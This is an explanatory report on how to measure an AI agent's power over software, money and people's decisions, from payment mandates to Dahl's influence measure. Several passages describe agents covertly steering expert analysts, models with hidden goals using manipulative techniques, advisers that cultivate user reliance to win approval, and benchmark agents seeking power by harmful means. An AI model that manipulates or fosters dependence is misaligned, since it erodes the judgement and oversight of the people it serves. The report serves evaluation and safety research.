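Payment systems for agents now let users set spending limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses "mandates", instructions that the user signs digitally. A user who is present for the purchase signs for a particular basket of goods, while one who won't be present signs in advance for a purchase that meets certain conditions, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The payment company Stripe offers a token that an agent can pass to a seller. The token works only for that seller, up to a set amount and until a set time. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, lets owners of agent wallets limit spending per transaction and per session.

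The payment system enforces these limits whatever the model does. They are much more informative than a count of tools. Stein's count of payment and trading tools shows that agents can increasingly make payments, but not how large those payments can be.

A limit on each transaction caps total spending only if the number of transactions is also limited. An agent that can spend $100 at a time and make one payment a minute could spend $144,000 in a day. Authorisations can also accumulate. If a user has signed ten advance mandates for $200 each and forgotten about eight of them, the agent can still commit $2,000. To find the most an agent can spend, an evaluator should add up all the authorisations that are still valid, then apply any limit on the account as a whole.

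An agent's power over money also depends on whom it can pay. With the same $5,000 limit, an agent that can pay anyone can do more than an agent that can pay only one approved stationery supplier.

### Legal thresholds describe models and firms

Some laws on advanced AI also use compute and money, but to decide which rules apply to a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places additional duties on developers whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, is above $500 million.

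These numbers measure how much compute was used to train a model and how large its developer is. Agents A, B and C could all run on the same model, and so have the same training compute and developer, although their discretionary resources are zero, $1.25 million and zero. If B's company raised B's limit from $5,000 to $5 million a day, B's ceiling would rise a thousandfold, but nothing would change under either threshold. An agent built on a small model that falls below both thresholds could control a larger budget than one built on the most advanced model.

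Legislators chose the thresholds to decide which models deserve closer attention, so this isn't a fault in them. Hooker (2024) describes the AI Act and a since-revoked US executive order as using compute thresholds to identify riskier systems. In *Measuring Training Compute*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls training compute a useful proxy for a model's capabilities until better measures are ready, and suggests it could be one of several triggers for testing a model directly.

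Total training compute is an imperfect proxy even for capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the usual method adds together the compute from a model's main training and later refinement, although some kinds of refinement, such as training a model to reason, can improve capabilities far more per operation than other kinds. The total also excludes the compute that an agent uses while it works. UK AISI, the institute behind RepliBench, found that this compute strongly affects how well agents perform on many tests.

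SB 53 comes closer to addressing what agents can do inside a company. As Chan and colleagues note, it requires each large developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company could include its agents' discretionary compute in that description, but this is a weaker requirement than having to report the amount.

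### Fungibility

A resource is fungible if its owner can easily exchange it for other things. Money is highly fungible within a market, but that doesn't make an agent's budget a good measure of its power in general. In articles published in the 1970s, the political scientist David Baldwin criticized a similar habit in the study of international relations. Analysts would add up a country's soldiers, weapons and wealth, and then be surprised when a strong country failed to get its way.

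Baldwin argued that a resource gives power only over particular people and for particular purposes. When North Korea seized the American spy ship Pueblo in 1968, the United States' nuclear bombers could deter a nuclear attack but were of little use for getting the ship back quickly. Prices let people compare a house with a car, but politics has no such common unit, so nobody can say how many votes a tank is worth.

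Robert Art argued in the 1990s that military power is more fungible than Baldwin allowed, because a country that protects its allies can gain an advantage in, for example, trade talks with them. But even on Art's account, there is no fixed exchange rate, which an evaluator would need to convert dollars into influence.

Converting between money and compute can easily misstate an agent's power. At an invented price of $2 per GPU-hour, Agent B's annual ceiling of $1.25 million would buy 625,000 GPU-hours. But B can only approve payments that other people have requested, so it can't buy any compute unless somebody submits an invoice for it. Conversely, an agent in a research company may have thousands of GPU-hours for experiments but no way to sell them or use them to pay a supplier.

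The rate also changes with the model. UK AISI found that newer models benefit disproportionately from extra compute, so the same 1,000 GPU-hours could enable much more next year than they do today. An evaluator who records only GPU-hours would miss any resulting change in the agent's power when the company replaces the model.

People sometimes reveal how much of another resource they would trade for agents. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their most advanced coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. In a separate question about staff, the median answer was 40% of the team. These are hypothetical trades by people in one company, and they reflect how useful the agents are to researchers, not what the agents could do with the compute if they worked for a goal of their own.

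It is safer to report dollars and GPU-hours separately, and to list next to each amount what the agent can use it for. Adding them makes sense only if the agent can trade one for the other, for example because it has an account with a cloud provider and permission to pay the bill.

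## Measuring economic and political influence

Agent C scored zero for software permissions and for money, although it advises a committee that allots $10 million. Any effect it has there is through influence, meaning a change it causes in the decisions of other people or institutions. Political scientists have worked for decades on measuring influence, and their methods suit an agent that only gives advice.

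### Dahl's measure

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed the best-known measure in *The Concept of Power* (1957). Dahl's definition, which heads the survey of definitions in *A mathematical theory of power* (2024), is that A has power over B if A can make B act in a way that B otherwise wouldn't. The amount of power is a difference between two probabilities:

amount = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w)

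In one of Dahl's examples, the US Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for this on television, and 0.1 if not. The president's power in this case is the difference, 0.3. Power can also be negative, as when a committee distrusts an adviser so much that the adviser's recommending X makes X less likely.

Such a figure applies only to the people and acts in the formula, so the president's 0.3 on taxes isn't evidence of power over judges. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) therefore separates the degree of one party's power over another from its scope (the range of the other party's choices it affects) and from what is at stake. An adviser that decides which film you watch may have a high degree of power over you, but its scope is narrow and the stakes are low.

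### Resources, actors and outcomes

*Three Approaches to the Measurement of Power in International Relations* (Jeffrey Hart, 1976) compares three ways to measure power: as control over resources, control over actors, or control over events and outcomes. Hart preferred the third because it could account for countries that depend on one another or act together. An AI agent's spending limit measures its control over resources. An agent that completely persuades one committee member controls an actor, but it does not control the outcome if the other members outvote that member.

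Voting in the European Economic Community shows how far resources can differ from influence. From 1958, its six members had a total of 17 votes in the Council of Ministers, and a proposal from the Commission needed 12 votes to pass. The Banzhaf index counts how often a member's vote would decide the result. For each member, the other five could vote for or against in 32 ways.

| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Cases in which its vote decides | Share of all such cases |
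|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 of 32 | 23.8% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 of 32 | 14.3% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 of 32 | 0% |

Luxembourg's vote could never matter on a Commission proposal. It would decide the result only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, and each of them had an even number of votes. Other decisions also needed at least four members in favour, which gave Luxembourg a deciding vote in one case, when the three large countries were in favour and Belgium and the Netherlands were against.

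The fraction of deciding cases equals Dahl's measure if every other member is equally likely to vote for or against. Under that assumption, France's vote in favour raises the probability that a proposal passes from 2/32 to 12/32, a difference of 10/32. Real members don't vote at random, and the index measures only the influence that comes from the voting rule. It leaves out any influence a minister from Luxembourg has by persuading colleagues. It would also leave out all of Agent C's influence, which comes from persuasion because Agent C has no vote.

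### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole describe the position of such an adviser in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. In their model, a manager has the right to choose a project, but finding out which project is best takes effort. The manager finds out with probability E, and a subordinate finds out with probability e. A manager who knows the answer uses it. A manager who doesn't will usually approve the subordinate's proposal, provided that their interests are similar enough. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

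(1 − E) × e

Suppose C always has a proposal, and the committee forms its own view 40% of the time. C's real authority is then 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, although the committee has all the formal authority. The committee may be acting sensibly, because checking every proposal would take time and C may usually be right.

The model also predicts that an overloaded manager loses real authority, because E falls. Pistillo and colleagues use this research to argue that formal human approval may not amount to a human decision. They say the volume and speed of AI work already force reviewers to either rubber-stamp it or pass the review to other agents.

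### Agent C's influence

Suppose the committee chooses option X with probability 0.8 if C recommends X, 0.2 if C recommends Y, and 0.5 if it gets no advice. Suppose also that the whole $10 million goes to the chosen option. These figures, like the results in the table, are invented.

| Measure | Result for C |
|---|---|
| Dahl's difference, compared with no advice | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Dahl's difference, compared with the opposite advice | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
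| Expected budget moved, compared with no advice | 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million |
| Expected budget moved, compared with the opposite advice | 0.6 × $10 million = $6 million |
| Empowerment over the committee's choice | about 0.28 bits |

The $3 million figure is appropriate for a claim about what the committee would do without C, and the $6 million figure for a claim about how much depends on C's choice of which option to recommend.

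C's empowerment was 1 bit when the evaluator recorded only its recommendation. If the evaluator records the committee's choice instead, C's advice works like a message on a noisy line that arrives wrong 20% of the time. The capacity of such a line is

1 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.28 bits

The capacity would be the same if the committee distrusted C and did the opposite of its advice 80% of the time, because C could get X by recommending Y.

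If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the choice is permanent, C's POWER is 0.6. C gets the better of two options, worth 2/3 on average, with probability 0.8, and the worse one, worth 1/3 on average, with probability 0.2. An agent with no influence would have a POWER of 0.5, and one that could decide alone would have 2/3.

C ranks first of the three agents at this level. Suppose A's drafts change nobody's decisions and B's refusals discourage staff from requesting $50,000 of purchases a year. These invented figures would put A at zero and B far below C's $3 million.

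### Scoring influence in games

In practice, nobody knows an agent's probabilities in advance. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan et al., 2023) introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, an early attempt to score influence. It consists of 134 text adventure games in which an agent chooses what a character does next. A language model labelled the scenes, and the benchmark uses the labels to score the economic, physical and social power the character gains, compared with a player who chooses at random. Agents trained to collect points tended to do so by harmful means, and steering them could reduce the harm.

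Separate scores for different types of power are useful because a single total wouldn't show whether a character became rich or persuasive. But human writers set the consequences of each choice beforehand, so the agent can't gain any power that the story doesn't offer. The scores therefore measure which opportunities an agent takes, which is closer to power-seeking than to power. The games also don't test whether an agent can change a real person's decisions, though more recent studies have tested models on real people.

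### Experts with a biased agent

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, reports a trial that comes close to agent C's situation. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 61 analysts with experience in working out cause and effect from data took part. Fifty used Claude Code, and 11 chose to work without an agent.

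The analysts had to advise a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether to expand a programme that gave farms advice. To do so, they made four choices, each between two reasonable methods. For example, they could measure productivity as harvest per hectare or harvest per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. For each choice, a coin toss secretly determined which method the agent would favour. The agent had to argue for that method without misrepresenting the data, and drop it if the evidence pointed the other way.

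The analysts chose the agent's method 86% of the time. Agreement was 92% on the measure of productivity, 90% on how to weight the data, 82% on the method of comparison and 81% on which farms to include, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

The researchers compared the 86% with an expected 50%. A coin toss determined the agent's method, so if the agent had no influence, its method would match the analyst's about half the time, whatever the analyst preferred. The 50% isn't based on the 11 analysts who worked alone. They aren't a proper control group because they chose to work alone and had less experience on average.

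We can convert the 86% into Dahl's measure, a − b, where a is the probability that analysts choose a method when the agent favours it and b is the probability that they choose it when the agent favours the alternative. The average agreement is (a + 1 − b)/2, so an agreement of 0.86 means that a − b = 0.72, a little higher than the invented 0.6 for agent C. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own preferences shape their answers, uses the same conversion, 2(p − 0.5), to estimate the share of biased answers.

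The average shift from working without an agent must be half of this, 0.36, even though nobody observed a comparable group without one. If p is the unknown probability that analysts would choose the method on their own, the two shifts are a − p and p − b, which average (a − b)/2 whatever p is.

Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued its case. Of these, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed, which helps rule out the possibility that they would have changed their minds anyway.

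The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% otherwise, a difference of 18 percentage points. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the agent had no effect) of 0.037 in a simple analysis and 0.069 in the main one. Both tests allowed for an effect in only one direction. Doubling the p-values to allow for either direction gives 0.074 and 0.138, so neither would meet the conventional 5% standard. The researchers' explanation is that the recommendation depended more on the calculated results and on a threshold for how much the programme had to raise productivity, but the agent had influenced the methods used for those calculations.

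Measuring only the four methods would give an influence of 0.72, while measuring only the recommendation would give 0.18. For a claim about where the cooperative's money goes, the relevant figure is 0.18.

The trial also suggests that asking people whether an agent influenced them is an unreliable way to measure its influence. In their explanations, 77% of the analysts reused at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Although 52% thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's, Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as the others.

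The 86% isn't a reliable measure of an ordinary agent's influence, because the researchers deliberately gave the agents strong preferences and tested only one task. TecnoAndroid also points out that people can accept a good argument for a defensible method without giving up their judgement. To check whether reviewers are still using their judgement, a company could submit deliberately flawed proposals, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest for approvals. A committee that accepts flawed proposals nearly as often as sound ones isn't responding to the quality of the arguments. This test probably makes reviewers look better than they are, because people check more carefully if they suspect a test.

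Influence can also affect how much evidence people require. In an experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared decision software that recommended an answer with software built around hypotheses. Participants performed equally well with both, but those who received recommendations accepted weaker evidence and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices. An evaluator who checks only how often C's committee decides correctly would miss this effect.

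### Persuasion and bargaining

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies of influence on the general public, with 10,101 participants. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, others talked to a model with only the hidden goal, and a control group read information cards. The studies separately measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and how far participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. How often the model used the techniques is evidence about its tendencies, but the changes in participants are the evidence about its influence, because an agent could use many manipulative techniques that don't work.

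In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This supports a claim about replacing a human persuader with an agent. The ratio alone doesn't give the size of the effect, because it would be three whether canvassers raised the share of donors by 1 percentage point and the agent by 3, or canvassers by 10 and the agent by 30.

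Agents can also influence economic decisions by negotiating. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them without consulting anyone during the bargaining. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had the more capable Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Opus got better prices, but people's average fairness ratings were almost identical, at 4.06 and 4.05, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Surveys of the people affected would not have revealed the difference here or in the trial with analysts.

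### Reliance that grows with use

Most of these experiments measure influence once, but people may come to rely on an adviser over months or years. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this process. With probability ε (epsilon), a person does what the advice says, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The adviser's messages can change ε:

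next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades, and η (eta) is how much a message increases reliance. The invented figures for agent C fit an ε of 0.6, since the committee would choose the recommended option with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Suppose C's ε was only 0.2 when the company first tested C, each meeting raises ε with η = 0.05, and ε never fades. After 14 meetings, ε is about 0.61. The expected budget that C moves has roughly tripled, from $1 million to about $3 million, although C's model and permissions have not changed.

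Oberman also shows why an adviser might learn to encourage reliance. In the model, the adviser receives approval for each answer, and people who rely on it more approve more. It can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. In Oberman's numerical example, the less helpful answer lowers approval by 0.1 immediately and raises it by 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. The later gains total about 0.097 in a 15-round session and about 0.102 in a 16-round session, so building reliance increases total approval only if the session lasts at least 16 rounds.

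The 16-round threshold is easy to misinterpret, because the danger in this example comes from long relationships. By the same arithmetic, the adviser would send only one such message in 16 rounds, raising reliance to 1%. In an endless relationship, it would send 64, raising reliance to about 47%.

In the model, testing reliance at launch gives no useful limit on later losses, because the conversations change reliance. A permanent cap on reliance limits how much control the person can lose from then on. Resetting the adviser's memory and the person's reliance often enough removes the reward for building reliance. Neither a cap nor a reset reverses decisions that the advice has already changed.

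This is a theoretical model, and Oberman doesn't estimate η or δ from data on real people. It assumes that people either follow the advice or ignore it, although in practice they often use it to make a different plan. It also omits the skill people lose by not practising, which a reset wouldn't restore. The model is still a good reason to repeat influence measurements and to report how long the people involved have been using the agent.

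### What people can still achieve

An evaluator can also measure how much power people retain. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a metric for this:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

The metric is W = log₂ Σ V(g)², where V(g) is the probability that a person achieves goal g, given their knowledge, their habits and how others behave, including the AI. The sum covers all the goals they might have. Heitzig and Potham recommend an exponent of 2, but it can be any number above 1. With an exponent of 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has W = log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A person who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, has W = log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, because the metric gives more weight to reliable control.

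We model C's committee as following the advice out of habit 60% of the time. The figures below are invented and assume that the committee would otherwise be certain to get the option it wanted.

| C's advice | Chance that the committee gets the option it wants | W |
|---|---|---|
| always matches what the committee wants | 1 | 1 bit |
| matches half the time | 0.7 | about 0 bits |
| never matches | 0.4 | −1.6 bits |

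C's influence by Dahl's measure is the same in all three cases. Heitzig and Potham's metric uses the AI's expected behaviour, so the committee's retained power depends on whether C's advice serves the committee's goals. A helpful C does not reduce that power. Oberman instead measures what people can guarantee whatever the adviser says. This is 0.4 in every row, because an adviser that is helpful today could still mislead them. Heitzig and Potham's metric is suited to claims about how the committee is doing now, and Oberman's to claims about what could go wrong.

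Heitzig and Potham combine several people's power by giving more weight to those who have least. In the simplest version, if two people each have two options they can achieve with certainty, the total penalty is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one has eight such options and the other has one, the penalty is higher, at 1/8 + 1 = 1.125, even though the total number of bits rises from 2 to 3. Heitzig and Potham designed the metric as a goal for AI systems to pursue. Using it as a measurement requires a model of how the AI and other people will behave and a list of possible goals. This is realistic for a committee with two options but not for a whole country.

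### Attribution and reverse causation

The most reliable way to attribute a decision to an agent is to randomise its advice, as in the trial with analysts. This is acceptable only if the committee would be content with either option, because otherwise the evaluator would be deliberately giving bad advice.

Randomising recommendations also takes many decisions. If C's true figures are 0.8 and 0.2, an evaluator who randomised 20 recommendations would estimate the difference of 0.6 with a margin of error of about ±0.35. With 100 recommendations, the margin would be about ±0.16. If the committee allots its budget once a year, even the smaller test would take 20 years. The evaluator could use smaller and more frequent decisions, but would then be measuring influence over those decisions rather than over the annual budget.

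Without randomisation, reverse causation can produce a very high score for an adviser with no influence. Dahl ran into this problem when ranking US senators by how much the Senate's decisions depended on their positions. A senator who guessed the majority's view in advance and adopted it, whom Dahl called a chameleon, would have ranked at the top. A language model trained on people's approval may also tend to recommend what they already want. If C had agreed with the committee in 95% of past decisions, C could have controlled the committee or learned its tastes.

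An evaluator can test for this by asking members to write down their preferences before they read C's recommendation, then counting how many switch when C agrees with them and when it disagrees. The result may be too low, because people who have committed to a preference in writing may resist advice they would otherwise have followed.

An agent may also influence which options people consider. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that Dahl's approach misses this kind of power, which an actor can exercise by keeping an issue off the agenda. If C chose X and Y from a list of 30 projects, randomising its recommendation between X and Y would measure only part of its influence. The evaluator would also need to vary the shortlist, for example by giving one committee C's shortlist and a similar committee one drawn up by staff.

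### Many copies of one adviser

Thousands of people may take advice from copies of the same model. *Automatic Authorities* describes how a system can have very little power over any individual but a great deal over the group.

Suppose 100 similar committees each allot $10 million with the help of a copy of C (again, the figures are invented). If each copy's preference depended on its own coin toss, their effects would largely cancel out, and about $500 million of the $1 billion would go to X-type options, usually within $100 million either way. If all the copies preferred X, the expected amount would be $800 million. Each committee's influence score is the same in both cases, so an evaluator who tested one committee at a time wouldn't detect the difference. The researchers who ran the Anthropic trial raise this concern about research and policy, where AI preferences that nobody chose could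 affect many decisions at once.

Copies can also reinforce one another within a single committee. Suppose five members decide by majority vote, and each privately consults a copy of C. Without advice, each member independently chooses X with probability 0.5. If every copy recommends X, each member independently chooses it with probability 0.8, and the committee chooses it with probability 0.94. The advice raises the probability of choosing X by 0.3 for each member and by 0.44 for the committee. Removing one copy would lower the committee's probability only slightly, so testing each copy by removing it alone would understate their joint influence. The evaluator should remove or vary all the copies together.

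Rates per conversation can look reassuringly low for the same reason. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* describes a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It found signs that the AI had distorted the user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, and the user's actions in about 1 in 6,000. That is roughly 1,150 and 250 conversations in the sample alone, and Claude's total use is much larger. But the study didn't compare these users' beliefs and actions with what they would have been without Claude, so the counts don't measure Claude's influence in Dahl's sense.

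### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence even if no single AI agent has much influence or seeks power. Governments and companies respond to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, organisations will have less reason to respond to people. Competition would push even reluctant organisations to hand over more work to AI. The economy, culture and the state would also affect one another. For example, companies that rely on AI could use their wealth to lobby for weaker rules.

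The argument depends on how much of people's present influence comes from their economic importance. It is much less convincing to someone who thinks that laws, elections and ownership would protect people even if their work had no economic value. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these protections rely in part on people's economic importance. The historical evidence is mixed, since among countries that fund themselves from oil instead of taxes, some are much less responsive to their citizens than others.

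Measuring one deployed agent can't settle how much economic and political influence AI has across a society. Oberman says that the guarantees in the advice model hold for a single relationship, and that the people who would enforce a cap on AI influence are themselves users of AI. Evaluators making claims about society therefore need variables that describe society, such as workers' share of national income, or how often governments change a policy that voters oppose but AI advisers recommend.

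## Checking whether a result carries over to another level

In this comparison, which uses invented figures, agents A, B and C each rank first at at least one level. The influence row shows how much money would be used differently over a year if the company removed the agent without replacing it.

| Level | Score | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level actions | empowerment per step | 10 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | A |
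| Software permissions | what it can change directly | 1,024 files | one payment request a day | nothing | A |
| Compute and money | most it can commit in a year | $0 | $1.25 million | $0 | B |
| Influence | money moved in a year | $0 | $50,000 | $3 million | C |

C leads one row and is last or joint last in all the others. Someone who saw only the first two rows would pick A as the agent to watch and overlook both the payments and the committee.

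A conclusion transfers if it also holds at another level. We have no general reason to expect conclusions to transfer between these four levels, because a complete record at one level may not determine the facts at the next. But mathematicians and social scientists have worked out conditions under which some conclusions transfer, and an evaluator can check whether a particular case meets them.

### Exact groupings

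An abstraction map sorts detailed states into groups. In a Markov decision process, the optimal value of a state (the most reward an agent can expect from there) survives the grouping if, for every action, any two states in the same group

1. give the same expected reward, and
2. have the same probability of leading to each group.

A grouping that meets both conditions is called a bisimulation. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the strictest kind of grouping.

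The proof is by induction on the number of steps the agent has left. With no steps left, every state has value zero. If states in the same group have equal value with n steps left, they also have equal value with n + 1 steps left, because they give the same reward now and then lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. Their values are therefore equal for any number of steps.

An MDP homomorphism is more lenient than a bisimulation because it also allows the same action to have different names in different states. Suppose "approve" is the left button on one payment screen and the right button on another. A bisimulation has to keep the screens separate because clicking left has different effects on them, but a homomorphism can merge them by matching the left click on one with the right click on the other. This is useful for deployed agents, which can often produce the same effect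 through different tools.

POWER is an average over many goals, so the condition on rewards has to hold for all of them. In their examples, Turner and colleagues use independent, uniformly distributed rewards, under which two states almost never have the same reward. A grouping can therefore change POWER even when it preserves all the probabilities, as merging the wordings of a log message did. POWER carries over exactly only if no goal's rewards depend on the detail the grouping drops.

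Suppose agent A makes one permanent edit to one of its 1,024 drafts. If every draft has its own reward, A's POWER is 1,024/1,025. A shop manager who cares only whether that draft is the price list would treat the other 1,023 drafts as one outcome, and A's POWER over goals like the manager's is 2/3. Both figures are correct because they cover different sets of goals.

A grouping that fails the conditions can still produce a model that looks reasonable. In an example by Allen and colleagues, an environment has four states and two actions, and the analyst merges the two middle states. If the agent acts at random, it spends equal time in each of them, so the merged model gives a 50% chance that a certain action takes the agent back to the first state. But if the agent has just left the first state by taking the other action, the chance is 100%. The merged state doesn't contain enough information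 to predict what happens next, so the model isn't Markov.

The estimated chance that an agent can do something also depends on how the agent behaved while the evaluator collected the data. An evaluator might merge "running with a saved login" and "running without one" into "running". If the agent had the login half the time in the logs, the evaluator would estimate a 50% chance that it can open the payroll. A new prompt that makes the agent log in first would raise this to 100%, even though nobody had changed its permissions.

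### Approximate groupings

In real systems, two states are rarely exactly alike. Finding an exact grouping can also require working out the optimal behaviour first, which defeats the purpose of grouping, as *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) therefore calculates how much an agent can lose if the states in a group are only similar.

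Their main result uses optimal Q-values. The optimal Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that for every action the optimal Q-values of any two grouped states differ by at most ε (epsilon). An agent could then work out the best policy in the grouped model and follow it in the detailed environment. Compared with the best possible policy, it would lose at most

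2ε / (1 − γ)²

The bound grows quickly as the discount rate γ approaches 1.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss | 200ε | 20,000ε |
| Largest possible total reward | 10 | 100 |
| Loss as a share of that reward | 20ε | 200ε |
| Value of ε at which the bound becomes meaningless | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The bound is 100 times larger at γ = 0.99, or 10 times larger as a share of the largest possible total reward. It becomes uninformative once it reaches that total, since no agent can lose more.

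Small differences between grouped states add up over time. Suppose two grouped states both give a reward of 1 at every step, but one of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance per step of sending the agent to a dead end with no reward. Their values differ by 0.009 when the discount factor γ is 0.9, but by 0.98 when γ is 0.99.

An evaluator is more likely to know the rewards and probabilities than the Q-values. If those differ by at most ε within each group, the bound is

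2ε × (1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

where |S| is the number of detailed states. With 1,000 states, this is about 1.8 million ε at γ = 0.9 and 2 billion ε at γ = 0.99. In the second case, the bound is meaningless unless ε is below about 5 in 100 million. A company's computer systems have far more than 1,000 states, so this version guarantees almost nothing about a deployed agent.

Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. Abel and colleagues tried their groupings on five small simulated problems with γ = 0.95. In one, an agent that drives a taxi to deliver passengers lost no reward at ε = 0.02, although the bound allowed a loss of 16 out of a possible 20. At a slightly higher ε, its reward collapsed. They attribute this to the grouping merging information without which the agent can't reach the goal. In a randomly generated problem with many nearly optimal policies, the reward fell gradually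 instead.

Breaking into an account resembles the taxi problem more than the random one, because a single password can make the difference between full access and none. An evaluator who treats "knows the password" and "doesn't know it" as one state could therefore lose most of the important information, even if the two look otherwise similar.

### The data-processing inequality

A simpler rule applies to empowerment and needs no assumptions about rewards. Summarising outcomes can't increase the information that an agent's actions carry into them. Let A be the action (not the agent), S′ the detailed outcome and Z a summary of S′. Then

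I(A; Z) = I(A; S′) − I(A; S′ | Z)

The last term is the information the detailed outcome would still give about the action to someone who already knew the summary. It can't be negative, so I(A; Z) is never larger than I(A; S′). This is the data-processing inequality. It holds for every way of choosing actions, so it holds for the maximum, which is empowerment. It also holds for the effective empowerment that Song and colleagues estimate, as long as both figures describe the same behaviour over the same period.

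Agent C's recommendation can carry at most 1 bit, so it can't carry more than 1 bit into the committee's choice. The figure for the committee's choice, about 0.28 bits, is within that limit.

A figure can be high at the detailed level and low or zero at the coarse one. Agent A has 10 bits of empowerment over its drafts. If the evaluator records only whether A edited the price list or another draft, A's empowerment is 1 bit, and its effective empowerment is about 0.01 bits if it picks drafts at random. If the evaluator records only that some draft changed, both figures are zero.

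The limit has four conditions that are easy to miss.

- It applies to bits, not to dollars. C's single bit moves $3 million.
- It doesn't apply to POWER, which can rise when an evaluator merges outcomes. Suppose an agent chooses between two folders, and a program then permanently selects one of the five files in that folder at random. With independent, evenly spread rewards, the agent's POWER is about 0.57 if each file has its own reward, because the agent can't choose the file. It is 2/3 if only the folders have rewards.
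- The evaluator may merge outcomes but not starting states. Suppose an agent handles eight kinds of request, all equally common, and always writes to the one file that matches the request. Its effective empowerment is zero if the starting state includes the kind of request, because its action never varies. It is 3 bits if the starting state is just "a request arrived".
- It applies to the true figures, so a low estimate from EELMA doesn't establish a limit.

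### Paths that the record leaves out

The inequality also requires that the action affect the coarse outcome only through the detailed outcome the evaluator recorded. This condition often fails because logs leave out what people do.

For example, an agent in a sandbox (a sealed test environment) might write a report that a manager reads. If the log records only that the agent saved a report, the agent's empowerment in the log is zero, even though the manager may base a decision entirely on the report's contents. Similarly, C's advice affects the committee's choice but changes none of the company's files or accounts.

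An evaluator can correct the limit by recording everything that leaves the sandbox, including text, but the limit may then be too high to be useful. If C can write a page of free text, the number of possible pages and the number of ways they might affect a reader are both astronomical. Restricting the output is more effective. If C can send only "X" or "Y" once a day for 250 days, this route can't carry more than 250 bits a year into anyone's decisions, however persuasive the model is.

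Agents can affect one another through people, and also through shared memory or connections that their operators don't know about. An evaluator who logs each agent separately may miss these effects and set a limit that the group can exceed.

### Agreement when something changes

Two descriptions of a system can match perfectly on past data and still give different predictions about what would happen if someone changed the system. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) examines when a coarse causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one. A causal model is a set of variables with equations describing how each depends on the others, and an intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. There are two ways to get from an intervention in the detailed model to a result in coarse terms.

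1. Make the change in the detailed model, work out what happens, and summarise the result.
2. Translate the change into coarse terms, make it in the coarse model, and work out what happens there.

The coarse model is faithful only if both routes lead to the same result for every intervention of interest.

A result can fail to carry over to another level, as Agent B's spending illustrates. B approves $300,000 of payments a year out of a possible $1.25 million, so the company might model its spending as 24% of its ceiling, which fits last year's accounts exactly. If the company halves B's daily limit to $2,500, this coarse model predicts that spending will fall to $150,000. But if B receives one $1,200 request each day, every request is still within the limit and spending stays at $300,000.

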